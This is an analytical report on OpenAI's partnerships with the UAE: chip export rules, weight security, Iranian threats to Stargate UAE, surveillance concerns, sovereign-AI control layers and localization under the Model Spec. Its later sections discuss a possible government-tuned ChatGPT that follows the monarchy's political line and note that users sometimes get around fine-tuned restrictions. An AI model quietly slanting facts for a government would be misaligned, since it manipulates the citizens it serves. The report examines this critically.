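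Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the rule corrupt. She said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family. MGX had also used a World Liberty digital currency to make a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports both points but found no evidence in the rule that these dealings influenced it.

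The US Commerce Department can punish misuse of chips in Abu Dhabi and refuse further supplies, but it cannot use a licence to switch off a chip there. Sending an installed GB300 to China or transferring it to an unapproved company inside the UAE still requires a licence. Controls on forbidden users and uses, such as weapons programmes, still apply, and the law firm Morgan Lewis warns exporters that ignoring a high probability of a violation counts as knowing about it. The threat to withhold supplies is probably stronger than any of these penalties, because most of the 5-gigawatt campus is still empty and AI chips age quickly.

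The July rule removes the chance to set conditions before each delivery. It contains no published security or reporting requirements for AI chips sold to the approved buyers, although the conditions of the 2025 licence presumably still cover any chips G42 bought under it. If G42's approval lapses in April, new licence-free deliveries stop, but the rule does not require G42 to return or shut down the chips it already has. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration, where officials had argued over G42's earlier licences.

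This matters for compute governance, the idea that governments can oversee AI by controlling the chips it needs. Such control is possible because chips are physical, countable and made by very few firms. Licensing lets officials review individual shipments, while a list of trusted companies requires them to judge each company correctly in advance. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other partners. Qatar's later deal has stricter written terms, since it comes with published security requirements.

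### Model weights and strategic computing abroad

To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a copy of the model's weights there, and export controls could not recover that copy if it were stolen.

OpenAI answered this concern in a short security paper in May 2025. It promised several layers of protection, including encryption, security built into the hardware, and a "zero-trust" network, which verifies every request, including those from inside the network. Nobody would get access to OpenAI's systems or models without its direct approval, and it would continuously oversee everyone who had access. It would also assess the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models might be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". OpenAI could therefore run an older or weaker model in Abu Dhabi and keep its best one in the United States.

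Withholding a model is the most convincing of these protections, because its weights cannot be stolen from a site that does not hold them. The others are less certain against a government with access to the building. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Georgia Tech broke the hardware protections of current Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. The attack, called TEE.fail, needs physical access, which a data centre's staff have. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organization, concluded that AI companies could not yet secure weights against the most capable state attackers anywhere, so keeping them in the United States would not guarantee their safety either. The Abu Dhabi site differs in that its builder, G42, is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser.

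OpenAI's paper does not name an outside auditor or identify the models or countries that would fail the company's review. OpenAI decides the outcome itself, and it would lose business if it found a partner's site unsafe.

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, it would still be unclear whether so much computing power should be outside the United States. The finished campus would have more than four times the planned capacity of Abilene, and a host government can tax it, cut its electricity or threaten to seize it in a dispute. The Middle East Institute, by contrast, argues that the United States needs foreign sites to have more computing power than China, because leadership in AI depends on the total amount available.

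Both arguments depend on how the campus is used. If American companies mainly use it to answer customers' requests, losing it would be expensive, but they could move the work. If they train their most advanced models there, or come to rely on it for a large part of their capacity, the UAE would gain leverage over them. The matching investment helps because it should keep American capacity growing alongside the campus. OpenAI lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle, but its paper sets no limit on how much the company may build elsewhere.

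### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

The campus first came under serious threat when Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Work on the campus continued, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

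By September the plan for one enormous campus was in doubt. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising it, and four of them expected a network of data centres spread across the country. The Reuters report, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes several proposed defences:

- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
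- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground halls, and possibly sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and timing. The 1-gigawatt cluster alone was already priced at $30 billion.

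Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from one missile. It would suit inference better than training, because separate sites can answer separate requests, while training works best with many chips close together. It would also create more buildings to guard against theft, and possibly more copies of the model weights. Housing servers inside a mountain in Fujairah would protect them from drones but not from technicians with access to them.

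### Testing "democratic AI" on the UAE

OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" when it announced Stargate UAE. The UAE's seven hereditary rulers choose its president, political parties are illegal, and the half-elected national council can only advise.

The UAE's record on surveillance is well documented. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, with spyware sold to governments, and concluded that the UAE was probably responsible. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and political rivals. Three of the former staff later agreed to pay $1.68 million to resolve US criminal charges over the work. The New York Times also reported in 2019 that American officials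 considered ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, a government spying tool. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. ToTok's co-creator denied that it spied on users.

People in the UAE also risk prison for what they say. A court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts. In July 2024, another court convicted dozens of activists and dissidents in a mass trial and sentenced 43 of them to life in prison. The government accused the defendants of setting up a terrorist organization. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called the trial grossly unfair.

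Supporters of the partnership argue that the UAE has the money and energy to build AI with another partner, and that an American supplier can set terms that a Chinese one would not. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Critics answer that the deal makes an unaccountable government richer and more capable, and gives the United States a reason to overlook how that government treats its people.

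The evidence that partnership brings influence is much stronger on China than on human rights. G42 changed its suppliers because American officials made that a condition of doing business. Nobody made a comparable demand about dissidents, and the life sentences came three months after Microsoft's investment in G42. This shows that partnership without such a demand achieved little, but not that a demand would fail. The July rule makes one harder to impose, because Emirati government agencies can now import AI chips without a licence, with no exception for the police or intelligence services. If OpenAI refused to help an agency monitor dissidents, the agency could run a downloaded model on its own machines.

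OpenAI set out its conditions for sensitive government work in its national-security principles of July 2026, fourteen months after it announced Stargate UAE. It acknowledges there that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In such cases, it says, strategic alignment alone should not be decisive, and it will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. It rules out mass domestic surveillance for every partner and says it may suspend or end a partnership.

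These are better tests than the definition of democratic AI in the launch announcement, which didn't cover how a partner governs itself. But two of the prohibitions depend on the partner's law. OpenAI won't support "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, or retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". In a country where criticizing the state can be a crime, a security agency could argue that its monitoring is authorized and that the criticism was unlawful. OpenAI could reject that argument by applying international human-rights standards, and its other criteria give it grounds to do so.

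OpenAI compares its future decisions to case law but promises to share the precedents only within the company, so outsiders may never learn what it decides. The principles cover national security and law enforcement, so they don't directly govern a national ChatGPT or the decision to build a data centre. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists countries that receive special access to the company's cyber-defence tools. The list includes Poland, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not the UAE.

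Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took a different position in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He had opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. But he now wanted Gulf investment because Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. He thought the investment could exceed $100 billion. He admitted that it would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

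Amodei's distinction between money and computing is partly sound, since a shareholder without special rights cannot seize a data centre or copy a model's weights. But he conceded that investors gain soft power from the prospect of investing more later. MGX now backs both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has accepted the data centre as well as the money, and in November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If OpenAI's own principles ever required it to suspend its work with the UAE, it would be acting against one of its investors and the builder of its largest foreign site.

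## What a partner country controls under "sovereign AI"

The term "sovereign AI" doesn't specify how much control a state must have. A ministry that stores its chat logs on a server in its own capital can claim to have sovereign AI, as can a country that owns its chips and trains its own model. OpenAI uses the term for services in which it keeps the model. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes how it adapts ChatGPT to different countries, the company wrote that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us".

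Nvidia did much to spread the term. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. The company defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country can meet that definition by running its data centres on Nvidia chips, which it cannot make itself and may need a US licence to import. In August 2025 Nvidia expected to earn more than $20 billion from sovereign AI in that financial year.

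Control of a sovereign AI service can be divided into layers: the land and electricity, the building, the chips, the stored data, the model weights, the model's behaviour, its updates, and the ability to switch the service off. A government can control several of these and still lose the service suddenly if another party can switch it off.

### Storing data, running a model and owning one

Data residency means storing a customer's data in a chosen country, whoever operates the service. OpenAI launched it for Europe in February 2025 and added nine countries that October, including the UAE, according to the updates in OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). Business customers in the UAE got it free, although the country's laws do not explicitly require companies to keep their data there. OpenAI's product applied to data at rest and not to data in use, according to VentureBeat's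 *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*, so a computer in the United States could answer a question from Abu Dhabi before the text was stored in the UAE. Cabral's *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* describes data residency more broadly, as both storing and processing data within a country's borders.

Local inference, which OpenAI calls inference residency, closes that gap by running the model on chips in the customer's region. OpenAI offered it in the United States and Europe from January 2026 and later in the UAE, the first country in the Middle East and North Africa to have both services, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The customer still sends text to OpenAI's model and gets text back, without handling the weights.

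The local service can also be more limited than the global one. An OpenAI help page listed only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT with UAE inference residency, and no image generation. OpenAI had reserved the right to keep some models out of some places in its 2025 security paper. That policy could explain the short list, but a shortage of local chips could explain it equally well.

Abu Dhabi's government is building on this service. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes four agreements that Emirati organizations signed with OpenAI on 2 November 2026. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models in its operations, and the state investor Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, agreed to spend five years bringing the models to government, businesses and schools.

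The remaining agreement concerns permits and certificates. Abu Dhabi is translating some of its regulations into a form software can read. A model compares each application with those rules and produces an assessment that officials can trace to the relevant rule. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, officials make the final decision, and a pilot is already running on food imports. The emirate therefore controls the rules and the decision, while OpenAI controls the model.

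The table compares this service with OpenAI for Germany, as its partners described it in September 2025, and with a government running an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Layer | Abu Dhabi's local inference | OpenAI for Germany | Open weights run by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, power and building | In the UAE, under UAE law | In Germany, under German law | The government or its contractor |
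| Chips | In the UAE, running OpenAI's service | SAP | The government or its contractor |
| Stored data | In the UAE, with OpenAI | SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud | The government |
| Model weights | OpenAI | OpenAI | The government has its own copy |
| Model behaviour | OpenAI sets limits; customers give instructions within them | OpenAI sets limits; customers give instructions within them | The government |
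| Updates | OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft | The developer releases them; the government chooses whether to install them |
| Power to switch off | OpenAI, or the UAE by closing the site | Delos; OpenAI and Microsoft could withdraw support | The government |
| Foreign law that applies | US law on data, exports and sanctions | US law on Microsoft and OpenAI, possibly on SAP | US export law on the chips |

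### Foreign law and the power to switch off

The Abu Dhabi service is subject to US law because OpenAI is an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can make a provider under US jurisdiction hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores that data. Storing data in Abu Dhabi also makes it easier for the Emirati authorities to obtain, which residents may not welcome, given the country's record of surveillance. The US government could also stop the service through export controls or sanctions.

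OpenAI for Germany offers stronger protection for data. OpenAI (2025) announced that SAP's Delos Cloud would support the service, using Microsoft Azure technology. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* objects that the CLOUD Act gives US authorities access to data held by American companies. But Delos is German, and if it alone holds the data and the encryption keys, Microsoft would have nothing readable to hand over. However, SAP does a great deal of business in the United States, so an American court might try to make it produce the data.

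Dependence on updates is a more serious weakness. If Washington barred Microsoft and OpenAI from supplying Germany, Delos could probably keep its machines running for a time, but without security patches or new models. Its right to keep using the existing model would depend on its contract with OpenAI.

Europeans had recent reasons to worry about this. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the Trump administration had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

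France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November. Some European technology firms want public bodies to buy European products whenever they are available. SAP is offering a compromise in which a German operator runs American technology. This protects a government better against foreign demands for data than against the American supplier withdrawing its technology. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which covers transparency, copyright and safety but gives governments no control over a service.

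A government that wants control of the model can download one and run it on its own servers. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, the larger of which runs on a single data-centre GPU. The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, and OpenAI cannot revoke it. The French company Mistral has released models on similar terms. Neither company can switch off a copy on a ministry's own server. US export rules still apply to the advanced chips, and the CLOUD Act applies if the ministry rents its server from an American company.

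A ministry that runs gpt-oss itself has to do its own testing, security and monitoring, which is a lot of work. By December 2026 gpt-oss was also well behind OpenAI's hosted models, though an older model may still be good enough for comparing food-import forms with written rules.

### How localization works and what OpenAI promised

Localization means adapting a shared model to a country's language, law and culture. Training a new model for each country would cost too much, so OpenAI fine-tunes an existing one, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Albergotti (2026) explains in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that fine-tuning can teach a model a local dialect by making better use of language samples in its original training data.

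Written instructions can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable system instructions, then those of the developer who builds an application, and then the user's. A ministry that builds a service on OpenAI's models counts as a developer, so its instructions rank below OpenAI's but above those of the citizen or clerk using the service.

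In February 2026 OpenAI explained how its existing commitments apply to localization. Its red lines cover every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. The company will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It also forbids using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. It commits to protecting users' privacy.

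OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A localized ChatGPT can sound different from the global one, but OpenAI rules out any change to the "substance or balance" of the facts it gives. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also label anything it adds.

These consumer promises can conflict. If ChatGPT left out every criticism of a government, the balance of facts would change even if ChatGPT disclosed the omission. OpenAI resolves the conflict in favour of the law, because the Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its limit on localization. A government can therefore require ChatGPT by law to leave out information, and users are entitled only to know that something is missing.

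Estonia is an easy case. In February 2026, OpenAI was piloting a localized ChatGPT for students there, using the local curriculum and teaching methods, which Estonian voters can influence. Curricula have political content, such as the Estonian lesson that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government disputes. But the historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so a model can teach it without distorting facts.

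The Estonian pilot seems to fall outside OpenAI's promise about facts. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities administer, and OpenAI encourages but does not require the administrators of organizations' subscriptions to follow its consumer promises. Malta's free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions should be covered, since Plus is a consumer product. The gap matters little in Estonia, where nobody has reported pressure to change the facts.

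### The UAE's government version

On the day OpenAI published its explanation of localization, the news site Semafor published Albergotti's report that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One anonymous source who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for government use.

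The consumer promises almost certainly do not cover such a version, because a government would use it through an organization's subscription or its own application, and OpenAI does not require either to follow them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity applies only to its own products, such as ChatGPT. A ministry could therefore tell its chatbot to defend the monarchy. If an official then asked for a neutral answer, the ministry's instruction would take priority, and no rule would require a notice.

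OpenAI would also have a more direct role than a supplier whose customer writes a partisan instruction. Albergotti describes a version that OpenAI was helping to fine-tune. If the anonymous source is right and OpenAI met the UAE's wishes, the company itself would be building the political line into the product.

The red lines would still apply, and whether the chatbot crossed them would depend largely on its audience. Helping officials draft letters in the government's preferred language is much like the work of a press office, but giving millions of citizens the monarchy's view through an unlabelled chatbot is much closer to large-scale manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* warns that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. The red lines do not define manipulation, so OpenAI would have to decide what counts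 as manipulation.

The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, so people could compare its answers with those of the government's version. This is a useful but limited safeguard, because Emirati law would restrict the global version too, although users would see a notice. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. Fine-tuning also gives only imperfect control over a model, and users sometimes get around its restrictions.

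On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the Model Spec with a new text organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines are unchanged and the ranking of instructions is essentially the same. However, Mowshowitz noticed more emphasis on obeying applicable laws among the rules that nobody can override. This could give censorship more weight in a country that restricts speech by law.

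*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that developers can change, so the gap for government versions probably remains. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

It is unclear whether OpenAI released the Emirati government version. The official account of the November agreements covers GPT models and local inference, but not a version of ChatGPT with its own restrictions on speech. The five-year agreement with Inception42 includes government use, so OpenAI could supply such a version without a separate announcement.

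### Dependence on one supplier

Altman has written that power over superintelligence will either be concentrated in a few companies or spread among the people, and that OpenAI wants to spread it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that he offers people access to AI but does not present competition among many providers as an alternative. OpenAI could give everyone access and still hold most of the power itself. For a partner country, this criticism rests on three premises:

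1. A government that builds its services on one foreign company's model depends on that company's prices, rules and survival.
2. The US government can put pressure on that country through export policy, because it controls access to advanced chips and can restrict American services.
3. Public services are costly to move once their staff, databases and procedures depend on one model.

If all three are true, each new agreement gives a company and a foreign government more influence over how a state serves its people, and makes it harder for the state to leave. Even if neither makes a threat, a ministry may avoid a dispute with Washington because it knows what it could lose.

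OpenAI's main reply is that only a few countries can develop frontier models, so the rest must adapt the best available AI. This is a good answer to anyone who wants every state to train its own model, but it doesn't justify relying on one supplier.

Governments can split their contracts between two suppliers to limit the power of each company, but if both are American, the US government keeps most of its leverage. Adding a Mistral model or running open-weight models domestically reduces that leverage too, though the chips will probably still come from Nvidia.

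A country that refuses access and waits for a domestic model may leave its doctors and teachers with worse tools for years. Civil servants without an approved service may paste official documents into personal accounts, where their ministry controls none of the layers. This argument for access is strongest where the open alternatives are poor, as they may be for tutoring in a small language, and weakest for routine tasks that an older model can do.

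The difficulty of switching is the premise a government can do most to change, provided it acts before it signs. Abu Dhabi could keep its machine-readable regulations in a format any model can use, along with a set of past applications and the correct decision on each. It could then test a replacement for OpenAI's model on real cases. If it has only instructions tuned to GPT, it would have to rewrite and recheck them before switching. The official announcement doesn't say who owns the translated regulations or whether another company's model could read them.
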